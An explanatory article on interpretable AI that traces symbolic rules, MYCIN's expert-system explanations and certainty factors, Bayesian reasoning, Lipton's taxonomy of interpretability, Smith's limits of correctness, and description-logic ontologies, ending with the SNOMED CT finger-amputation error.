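# Symbolic, knowledge-based and probabilistic graphical approaches to interpretable AI

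## Explicit models, neural networks and what it means to understand them

Symbolic, knowledge-based and probabilistic graphical approaches to artificial intelligence (AI) represent knowledge in a form that a person can, at least in principle, read. This may be if-then rules, axioms in formal logic, or a graph of named variables, such as "smoker" and "lung cancer", with probabilities attached. All of these are explicit models, whether written by people or machines. Neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, instead store what they have learned in billions of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs. Explicit models seem like the obvious way to achieve it, and some researchers also hope to base safety proofs on them. Whether either hope is reasonable depends on what "understand" means and on what a proof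 about a model can establish.

### Rules and weights

A hospital ward might use the rule "if a patient has a fever and a positive blood culture (bacteria grew in a sample of the patient's blood), conclude that the patient has a bloodstream infection". A doctor can read this rule, dispute it or delete it. Symbolic AI works entirely this way, representing knowledge as discrete symbols and drawing conclusions by explicit rules for manipulating them. The stored facts and rules make up its knowledge base, and inference is the computation that derives conclusions from a model and the given evidence. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, count a representation as symbolic only if it comes with defined operations, as a logic or a computer program does. A chatbot's written reasoning is readable but does not qualify by default, because nothing executes or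 checks it.

A neural network consists of simple numerical units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, which often just replaces negative sums with zero. Programmers choose the layout and the training procedure, but not the weights, which the procedure adjusts little by little to reduce errors on example data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how the network learns but not what it learns. A network trained on patient records might flag the same patients as the ward rule and still contain nothing that a doctor could identify and remove.

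In large language models, a neuron rarely matches a single concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in the space of neuron activity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposing pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so the network loses little by letting them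 overlap, but each neuron then responds to several of them. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that even features whose directions do not overlap will make neurons respond to several features if those directions do not line up with the neurons.

### From logic programs to hybrids

Both traditions date from the 1950s. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a neural network with a single layer of 512 adjustable weights, followed a few years later. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how few patterns a single layer could recognise, and by the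 1980s neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks.

Symbolic AI meanwhile moved from general reasoning to specialist knowledge. Programmers interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules, creating what they called expert systems. The best-known early example is MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. The historian Thomas Haigh describes the resulting industry in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. The computer maker DEC used a system called XCON, with 480 rules in its first release, to turn customers' orders into manufacturing configurations, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC also had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, and the market collapsed in what people came to call the AI winter. (Haigh thinks this was the only one, and that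 the "first AI winter" of the 1970s never happened.) Cyc, an enormous attempt to write down everyday knowledge, survived but didn't reach its original goal. In this account, expert systems failed commercially because of the cost of keeping the rules up to date and hiring people who could do it, not because anyone found the rules impossible to read.

Early expert systems also handled uncertainty badly. Some attached confidence scores to their conclusions, but computed them by arbitrary rules. From the mid-1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, graphs of named variables that update degrees of belief by the laws of probability as evidence arrives. His 1988 book led many AI researchers to adopt probabilistic methods. Interest in neural networks was reviving at about the same time. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a practical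 way to train networks with several layers, and in 2012 AlexNet, built by Hinton and two students, easily won a major image-recognition contest. That victory began the present era of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that a system of the kind Pearl imagined can support its output with a chain of meaningful relationships, whereas the learned weights of a neural network have no documented link to particular pieces of knowledge.

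Researchers remained interested in symbols after deep learning succeeded. In the years of GPT-3, an early large language model, *Neurosymbolic AI* in Communications of the ACM reported that a growing number of researchers wanted to combine symbols with deep learning, partly to recover guarantees that programmers take for granted, such as that money leaving one bank account always arrives in another. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected any special mechanism for symbols and called explainability a "non-issue". Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano's *Symbols and Neurons* reviewed 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep networks. It classed 45% of them as hybrids and found that activity increased after 2020.

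### Consequence and probability

In logic, a conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. For example, the premises could be the ward rule and the facts that a patient has a fever (A) and a positive culture (B). A, B and infection (C) can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations. A, B and the rule are all true in only one of these, and C is also true in that one, so C follows. However, A does not follow from the rule and C, because an infected patient with no fever violates neither premise.

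A system is sound if every conclusion it derives follows from its premises. Philosophers often call an argument sound only if its premises are also true. Computer scientists don't require true premises, so a sound system with a false rule in its knowledge base can derive false conclusions through valid reasoning.

Most evidence does not settle a question outright, and for that one needs conditional probability. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the share of the cases with E in which H also holds:

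P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a bloodstream infection. A fever is present in 90 of the infected patients and 180 of the other 900. Since 90 of the 270 patients with a fever are infected, the probability of infection given fever is 90/270, or one in three. The probability of fever given infection is much higher, at 90/100, but people often confuse the two.

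New evidence can raise or lower a probability. Suppose 180 of the 270 feverish patients had surgery the day before, and surgery can itself cause a fever. If only 10 of these 180 are infected, the probability of infection for a feverish patient who just had surgery drops to 10/180, about 6%. For the other 90 feverish patients, 80 of whom are infected, it rises to 89%. In ordinary logic, by contrast, once C follows from some premises, adding another premise cannot stop it from following.

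### What counts as understanding a model

That rules are interpretable and neural networks are not may sound too obvious to need an argument. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, denied it. His complaint was that researchers used the word "interpretable" without saying which of several properties they meant, and he separated them:

- A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output.
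- It is decomposable if each part has a meaning of its own, as when a branch in a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it settles on a single solution. Linear models have this property, and deep networks do not.
- A post-hoc explanation is an account that someone, or some other program, gives after the fact: a sentence, a heat map over an image, a similar past case. It need not reveal how the model works.

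The ward rule is easily simulatable and decomposable. Ten thousand such rules would still have meaningful parts, but nobody could step through them all, and Lipton concluded that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Size is less of a problem when the purpose is to check a single decision. Each decision follows one path through a tree, so a person may be able to check it even if the tree is far too large to understand as a whole.

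A model can mislead even when each of its parts has a plain English label. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu risk. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader who takes the weight for the effect of the vaccine could therefore get the sign wrong. Lipton's terms are still in use, though researchers have not agreed on what interpretability means. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by these terms, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, and describes interpretability as ill-defined.

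Post-hoc explanations have the advantage of requiring no loss of accuracy. People also explain their own decisions after the fact, and may not know how they reached them. The danger is that an explanation can be plausible but wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses moves in a game while another learns to produce explanations like those that human players gave. Training rewards the second model for sounding like a human player, whether or not its explanations reflect how the first model chose its moves.

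### Traces and justifications

Symbolic systems seem to avoid this danger because they can produce a trace, a record of the computation itself. For the ward rule, the trace would read "fever present, culture positive, rule applied, infection concluded." Barez and colleagues likewise contrast rule-based systems, which can show the rule they ran, with modern language models, which can show nothing comparable.

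The trace is accurate, but it doesn't explain to a student why a positive culture matters. Blood is normally free of bacteria, so bacteria that grow from a sample probably came from an infection, unless they got in from the skin when the nurse drew the blood. The rule contains none of this reasoning. Swartout identified the general problem in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981). Programmers need this background knowledge while they write the program, but the program runs without it, so it never enters the code. A system that translates its code or trace into English can describe what it did, but not why that was reasonable, unless someone has typed in the reasons as ready-made text.

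Swartout uses "justification" to mean a reason to think a rule is right. Logicians also use the word for a minimal set of axioms from which a conclusion follows. Such a set shows what the conclusion depends on but gives no reason to believe the axioms, so it is closer to a trace than to a justification in Swartout's sense.

### Three questions

When someone calls an AI system understandable or provably safe, it helps to ask separately whether the conclusion follows from the model, whether a person can understand the model, and whether the model matches the world. A proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the model.

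The classic argument for this is Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a talk to physicians campaigning against nuclear war. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. The people assessing the threat thought an attack unlikely, in part because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody retaliated. Smith argued that proving the warning software correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, a formal description of the behaviour its designers want. The designers base both the program and the specification on the same model of the world. If they have not thought of the moon, both omit it, and the program can still be proved correct. Smith added that simulations have the same limitation because they also rely on that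 model.

Specifications can also fail to capture what people want in much simpler settings. Smith imagined a program that, given a number C, must find A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the programmer then requires that neither A nor B equal 1, the program could return −1 and −14.

A guarantee is a proved statement about a system that holds if its stated assumptions hold. The failures involving the moon and the missing condition both fell outside the proof. Smith thought that computer scientists should speak of "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions instead of "correctness". The software safety specialist Nancy Leveson later made the same point about formal verification, and added, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe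 requirements". Researchers who verify programs have replied to a similar attack by the philosopher James Fetzer, protesting that their field never promised absolute certainty about physical machines and that its papers carefully describe the limits of proof. That is a fair defence, but it concedes Smith's main point. Smith granted that proofs are useful, not least because anyone who attempts one has to spell out the model and often finds mistakes.

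A system can do well on one of the three questions and badly on another. If skin bacteria contaminate a feverish patient's blood sample, the conclusion "infection" follows logically from the ward rule, and any doctor can read the rule, but the patient may not have an infection. A neural network might predict infections more accurately than the rule without anyone understanding how.

Understanding a model gives people a chance to notice that it is wrong. Lipton describes a model, trained on hospital data, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Patients with asthma did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. A doctor who can see how asthma affects the model's predictions has a good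 chance of catching this problem, which a proof that the model computes its risk scores correctly would not reveal.

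## Rule-based expert systems and explanations built from their reasoning

In spring 1972, doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, a program that would advise physicians on bacterial infections and explain its advice. In the preface to *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) describe the first version as an experiment on whether if-then rules could make a program perform at an expert level and also be flexible and understandable. They concluded that the rules could, and the evidence on performance supports them. As for understanding, a member of the same group soon found that a person could read a rule and follow everything MYCIN did with it without learning why the rule was right.

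### From a goal to a question

MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 three years later. Under rule 009, for example, if an organism is Gram-negative (it loses the dye in a standard laboratory stain) and spherical, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it belongs to the genus Neisseria. Programmers wrote the rules in a vocabulary of 60 elements, each with an English template. Scott, Clancey and colleagues point out in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that this allowed MYCIN to translate a newly added rule into English without anyone having to write a description of it.

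A program can run rules forwards, from the facts to whatever follows. MYCIN mostly ran them backwards. In backward chaining, the program starts with a goal, finds the rules that could settle it, and treats their conditions as new goals. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, traces the start of a consultation:

1. The top rule, 092, recommends drugs if the patient has an organism that requires therapy, so MYCIN has to establish whether there is one.
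2. By rule 090, organisms associated with significant disease require therapy. MYCIN now has to find out whether the organism is significant.
3. By rule 038, an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. For that, MYCIN needs the site of the culture.
4. No rule can infer the site, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

MYCIN asks the doctor for laboratory results and uses its rules only if the doctor doesn't know them. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug worked, it tries the rules first. It checks a rule's conditions in order and drops the rule as soon as one fails, which avoids some pointless questions. When someone adds a rule, MYCIN files it under the quantity it helps determine and tries it whenever that quantity becomes a goal, so nobody has to specify how the new rule connects to the old ones.

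### Certainty factors

MYCIN's medical experts rarely claimed that a finding proved anything. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, they used phrases such as "lends credence to". Shortliffe and Buchanan turned these judgments into certainty factors, numbers from −1 (disproved) to +1 (proved). Zero means there is no evidence or the evidence balances out.

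Suppose a rule has a factor of 0.8 and three conditions, which MYCIN holds with certainties of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The premise as a whole gets the lowest of these, 0.6, and the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, the combined factor is

a + b(1 − a)

With 0.6 and 0.5 this gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 to certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules does not affect the result.

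MYCIN originally totalled the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately and subtracted the second total from the first, so one contrary finding could cancel many favourable ones. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, but a single opposing rule with a certainty factor of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. MYCIN treated a condition as true only if its certainty factor exceeded 0.2. From about 1977, the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which gives about 0.99 in this example.

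A certainty factor looks like a probability but isn't one. For evidence e in favour of a hypothesis h, Shortliffe and Buchanan defined it as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

CF = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams showed that certainty factors can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. If the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9, its factor is 0.5. If it raises the probability of another from 0.2 to 0.8, the factor is 0.75, although the second hypothesis is still less probable. Adams could derive much of the combining scheme from ordinary probability theory, but only by assuming that the pieces of evidence are independent. That assumption severely restricts the values the factors can take together. If one patient in 11 has a disease and one finding supports it with a factor of 0.7,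 the factor for a second independent finding can be no more than about 0.04. The experts who supplied MYCIN's factors did not know about this limit.

The certainty factors also reflected how dangerous it would be to miss an infection. One rule suggests treating burn patients for Pseudomonas and leaves out other organisms that infect burns, because Pseudomonas infections are often fatal and resist common antibiotics. The project's review, *Major Lessons from This Work*, concludes that a certainty factor is better understood as a measure of how important acting on a conclusion is. A doctor who interpreted "0.8" as the program's confidence in a diagnosis would therefore misread it, much as a reader could misread the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu model.

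These faults seem to have done little harm to MYCIN's advice. The program recommended drugs against a group of likely organisms and did not have to pick the most likely one. Its experts needed only four or five levels of strength, and the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 hardly mattered. Adams thought the scheme worked because MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and he expected it to do worse in many other fields. Researchers later turned to Bayesian networks instead.

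### WHY and HOW

During a consultation, MYCIN records in a history tree each goal, the rules it tried, and why any of them failed. The user can type WHY to move up the tree towards the main goal, or HOW to move down towards the evidence.

In a MYCIN consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism and prints rule 037, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. The established conditions are that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. When the doctor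 types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and replies that it needs the category to identify the organism by rule 003.

Next the doctor asks HOW the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN cites rule 027, which supported that conclusion with a factor of 0.8 and the alternative, that the organism grows only without oxygen, with a factor of 0.2. When the doctor asks HOW it established the Gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question, because the Gram stain came from the doctor's answer rather than from a rule.

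Doctors can also ask why MYCIN did not reach some other conclusion. Since the history tree has no entry for rules the program never tried, MYCIN searches the knowledge base for rules that could have led to that conclusion and reports what prevented their use.

All of these answers are traces, drawn from the rules and records that produced the advice.

### Ten cases of meningitis

An early study of MYCIN's advice was hard to interpret because the judges knew which recommendations came from the program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded study, published in 1979 as *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from the files of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists,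 a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received to this set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions, which were presented in random order and a uniform format. The specialists were not told that one of the prescribers was a computer.

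| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable, out of 80 | Cases approved by most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
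| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. Yu and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, which is not surprising because one of them, a student, scored only 30%. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but they suggest that it was about as good. The modest scores partly reflect disagreement among the judges. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone, while the other four judges wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice.

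The treating doctors did as well as MYCIN on two of the three measures, but they did so by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. The judges saw no explanations, so the trial tested only the quality of the advice.

### Why doctors did not use it

MYCIN never went into routine use. The team planned to try it on hospital wards but never did, and stopped developing the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives mostly practical reasons. A consultation required typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about data already stored on other computers in the same building. Doctors could not enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it. They preferred to phone a specialist. MYCIN also needed an expensive computer and covered too few diseases to justify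 the cost.

MYCIN's builders had assumed that doctors would adopt a program that performed well on a problem doctors often got wrong, but they later called this assumption naive. In a survey, physicians told them that explanations were also necessary. The builders admitted that MYCIN's explanations gave only a narrow and often unclear view of its reasoning.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who had joined the project in 1975, discovered the deeper problem when he used MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, his program for tutoring medical students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reports his surprise at how little the explanations could help students. The team had assumed that rules good enough to solve cases would be good enough to teach from.

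One MYCIN rule forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and teeth and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule does not include this reason, and MYCIN does not need it, because it is the same for every child. But a doctor who sees only the rule cannot judge when to break it, for example when a child would otherwise die of an infection.

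MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. Whoever wrote a rule chose the order of its conditions, often for a good reason that nobody recorded. When several rules bear on the same goal, MYCIN tries them in numerical order. It may ask about alcoholism before steroids because the rule about alcoholism is number 535 and the one about steroids is 543.

Conditions in a MYCIN rule can look alike but serve different purposes. One rule requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition keeps MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks, but nothing in the rule distinguishes it from medical evidence. The knowledge base also lacks even basic classifications, such as the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

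A faithful trace of a system's reasoning can look odd. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. The user types WHY three times and learns that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed, that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received steroids, and that steroids affect which organisms are likely to cause meningitis. The medical causes run in the opposite direction. Steroids impair the immune system, and bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can then cause an infection. MYCIN's chain is a quick way to rule out steroids, but the explanation presents it in the same form as any medical inference.

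The program did not contain the reasons for its rules, and experts often did not know them either. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, many could not, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively. Justifications also have no natural stopping point. The justification for the tetracycline rule, for example, soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds.

Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already accept, such as that black teeth are undesirable. That seems right, but it means a satisfying explanation can be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited this explanation, though it is still a good way to remember the rule.

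He addressed this by writing down the missing knowledge. One of his programs restated the conditions in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. It explained, for instance, that alcoholism allows organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs and weakens the body's defences. NEOMYCIN, a redesign of MYCIN that was under way by the autumn of 1979, separated the diagnostic strategy from the medical facts.

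MYCIN's builders came to agree with the criticism. The system could translate its rules into English automatically, but when asked why they did not publish the rules for doctors and students, the builders replied that this would not help those readers, because the rules left out causes and strategy and were "not readable as text".

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) thought his earlier criticism had not gone far enough. He had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but now wrote that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been a better label. He had also treated justifications as objective records of why a rule is correct, but now preferred to treat them as design notes that record what was wrong with the previous version and in what use the fault appeared. On this view, whether a program is a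 "glass box" depends on who uses it and how they work. Given another chance, he would have asked students to find real cases that MYCIN got wrong and explain the failures.

That is good advice for anyone who needs to know where a model stops matching the world, but the earlier criticism still applies. Students can explain a failure much more easily if someone has recorded what the rule was for.

### Generating the reasons with the program

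Swartout, who diagnosed the same problem, tried to keep the reasons from getting lost in the first place. His system XPLAIN, described in a 1983 article in *Artificial Intelligence*, used an automatic programmer to write the advisory program from two inputs: a domain model, containing facts about causes and effects, and a set of domain principles, containing general methods for reaching goals. The automatic programmer broke a broad goal, such as giving a drug safely, into smaller and smaller steps until it had working code, and recorded which facts and principles had led to each step.

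Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild much of a program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly excessive doses. The program lowers the dose if the patient has high blood calcium. An ordinary trace would show only that rule. XPLAIN could use the record to explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart muscle more prone to fire by itself, which can lead to a fatal rhythm, so a patient with high calcium tolerates less of the drug.

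The explanation is faithful both to how the program was built and to what it did. But someone still has to write the domain model, and an error in it will produce a wrong program and a coherent justification for it.

In a 1995 experiment published in *MIS Quarterly*, Richard Ye and Paul Johnson tested whether the kind of explanation matters to users. Twenty practising auditors judged the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, which offered three kinds of explanation: a trace of the reasoning, a justification giving the reasons behind it, and an account of the overall strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications had the largest effect. This fits what Clancey and Swartout believed users were missing. But the experiment was small and measured acceptance rather than understanding. A persuasive justification for a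 bad conclusion could do more harm than a trace.

### Getting knowledge in and keeping it current

By 1984 MYCIN's builders regarded getting rules from experts as the main bottleneck in building expert systems. They could not simply copy rules from textbooks, and their attempts to let experts enter knowledge without a programmer's help largely failed. Experts found it easier to criticise the program's handling of a particular case than to state general rules, and their first attempts at rules were often too broad. When experts used different concepts, the team had no tool for reconciling them and relied on one person, the knowledge base "czar", to keep the rules consistent.

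MYCIN still had gaps. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told it that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the liquid that surrounds a fetus. MYCIN accepted this, even though it had a rule that male patients are not pregnant.

Rules were also less independent than they looked. Suppose an expert thinks that any of the findings A, B or C supports a conclusion with a strength of 0.5, however many of them are present. MYCIN's format required a separate rule for each finding. If a patient has all three, the rules combine to give 0.875. Each rule matches what the expert said about one finding, but the total should still be 0.5. To avoid such errors, rule writers had to look at related rules before choosing a rule's strength, which modularity was supposed to make unnecessary.

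XCON, DEC's system for configuring computers, had this problem on a much larger scale. It ran its rules forwards, at each step finding all the rules that matched the partly configured computer and choosing one to apply. It preferred rules that matched recent changes and had more specific conditions, so adding a new rule could stop an unedited old one from running. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown from 480 rules to 6,200, and that about half of them changed every year as DEC's products changed. That is roughly 60 rules a week, each of which might affect others.

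XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to modify. DEC's engineers began rewriting it in a new rule language, RIME, which required them to state explicitly how the configuration task broke down into steps. Like Clancey, they had concluded that the strategy needed to be written separately from the rules.

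## Knowledge bases in formal logic

Knowledge bases in formal logic complete the separation that Clancey and DEC's engineers wanted. They contain only statements about their subject, and a general-purpose program called a reasoner derives the consequences. The order of the statements does not affect the consequences. But every statement needs a precise meaning, which the popular notations of the 1960s and 1970s did not provide.

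### Links without a fixed meaning

A semantic network is a diagram with nodes for concepts and labelled links between them. A link labelled "treats" from "penicillin" to "pneumonia" could mean that penicillin cures every case of pneumonia, that it cures some cases, or that doctors often prescribe it. A human reader picks a sensible meaning without noticing the choice. In a program, the link's meaning depends on how the code uses it, so the same link may mean different things in different programs.

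Woods (1975), in *What's in a Link*, wrote that there was "currently no 'theory' of semantic networks". He wanted designers to spell out what each type of link meant. He added that a network must be able to represent a proposition without asserting it, as a doctor does when writing down a suspected diagnosis. In his view, after translating a sentence into a diagram, someone still had to specify when the diagram was true.

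Frames, which Marvin Minsky proposed in 1974, had the same problem. A frame is a record with slots. The frame for "hand" might have a slot for the number of fingers, normally filled with five. More specific frames inherit the values of general ones. According to the overview *Frame-Based Systems*, researchers at first defined the meaning of frames and inheritance only by what their programs did. The logician Patrick Hayes then argued that frames were mostly a new notation for parts of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". This made frames less original but solved the problem, since logic already had a theory of when statements are true. In *Meaning and Links*, Woods extends his questions about diagrams to the columns of database tables and the objects in computer programs.

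### Three axioms and a conclusion

Description logics, which grew out of this work, are restricted logics for defining concepts and relating them to each other. People use them to write ontologies, formal vocabularies of concepts and relations with axioms that say how they are connected. Here is a very small one:

1. BacterialMeningitis ⊑ ∃causedBy.Bacterium
2. Bacterium ⊑ Microorganism
3. ∃causedBy.Microorganism ⊑ InfectiousDisease

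Each concept name stands for a set of things, and each relation, such as causedBy, stands for a set of pairs. The expression ∃causedBy.Bacterium stands for the set of things caused by at least one bacterium. An axiom C ⊑ D is true if every member of C is in D. The first axiom therefore means that every case of bacterial meningitis is caused by a bacterium, and the third means that anything caused by a microorganism is an infectious disease.

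Every case of bacterial meningitis has a cause that is a bacterium (axiom 1), and that cause is a microorganism (axiom 2), so the case is an infectious disease (axiom 3). This holds for any sets that make the three axioms true, so BacterialMeningitis ⊑ InfectiousDisease follows from them. A reasoner can classify a whole ontology by working out every such relation between its named concepts.

The truth conditions settle what "⊑" and "∃" mean, though not which real things the name "Bacterium" stands for.

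### The price of saying more

One reason not to use all of first-order logic is that no algorithm can decide, for every set of first-order statements, whether a given conclusion follows. Restricting the language can make the problem decidable, and sometimes quick to decide, but it is hard to predict which restrictions will do so.

In a classic 1984 result, Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque showed that a small addition to a description language can make reasoning in it much harder. Their initial language could describe "a person with at least one child" or "a person whose children are all doctors", and checking whether one description was a special case of another took polynomial time in the length of the descriptions. They then added a way to narrow a relation, so that the language could also describe "a person whose female children are all doctors". With that addition, every known algorithm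 for the check takes exponential time in the worst case.

In a later survey, Levesque and Brachman observed that expressive power is often the ability to leave things unsaid. A richer language can record that a patient has either *E. coli* or *Klebsiella*, whereas a simple database has to record which one. A reasoner may have to consider both cases to find out what follows, and 20 independent statements of this kind produce more than a million combinations.

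The description logic EL avoids this by leaving out "or" and "not". It keeps "and" and "some", as in the meningitis example, and reasoners can classify an EL ontology in polynomial time. EL is expressive enough for much of medical terminology, but it cannot state that a part of a part is also a part, and the workaround caused problems.

### Rules with exceptions

Many medical statements are nearly always true. The human heart lies on the left side of the chest, but in a few people it lies on the right. If a knowledge base states that every heart is on the left and someone enters a patient whose heart is on the right, the knowledge base contradicts itself. In ordinary logic, every statement then follows from it, because the premises can never all be true while the conclusion is false. Someone could change the axiom to exclude people with this condition, but the reasoner could then not conclude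 that a new patient's heart is on the left until the condition had been ruled out. Most medical rules also have more than one exception.

Nonmonotonic logics allow new facts to cancel old conclusions. In Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, one can write a rule that a human heart is on the left unless known facts contradict this. If someone then adds the fact that a particular heart is not on the left, the rule no longer applies to that heart and the conclusion is withdrawn.

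Defaults can also conflict. Birds normally fly and penguins normally don't, but a penguin is also a bird. *Frame-Based Systems* reviews work that used the structure of the network to resolve such conflicts, giving precedence to information about the more specific class. This doesn't help when neither class contains the other. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, the rules don't determine whether a Quaker Republican is a pacifist.

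Reasoning with defaults takes more computation, because the reasoner has to check that nothing contradicts a default before applying it. Conclusions drawn by default are also harder to explain. They depend partly on what the knowledge base does not contain, which a list of the axioms used would leave out.

### When losing a finger meant losing a hand

In a logic without defaults, a list of axioms can fully explain why a conclusion follows. The three meningitis axioms, for example, form what logicians call a justification, a minimal set of axioms that entails the conclusion. Without the second axiom, the set of microorganisms could be empty, and the other two axioms could be true while the conclusion was false.

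SNOMED CT is a very large medical ontology whose terms clinicians use in electronic health records. Its reasoner inferred that every amputation of a finger was an amputation of a hand. Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn report in *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL* that it also classified finger amputations as arm amputations. A search for patients who had lost a hand could therefore have returned patients who had lost only a finger.

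The error came from the workaround for parts. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, explain that SNOMED CT represented each body part by three concepts: the whole hand, the parts of the hand, and a broad concept covering both. They reproduce the error in an ontology of 12 axioms, four of which are responsible:

1. A finger amputation is an amputation whose site is the finger or any part of it.
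2. A hand amputation is an amputation whose site is the hand or any part of it.
3. Parts of the hand fall under "the hand or any part of it".
4. The finger and its parts are parts of the hand.

Axioms 3 and 4 imply that the site of a finger amputation always counts as "the hand or any part of it", so the operation is a hand amputation by axiom 2. The same reasoning with "injury" in place of "amputation" shows that an injury to the finger is an injury to the hand, which is correct.

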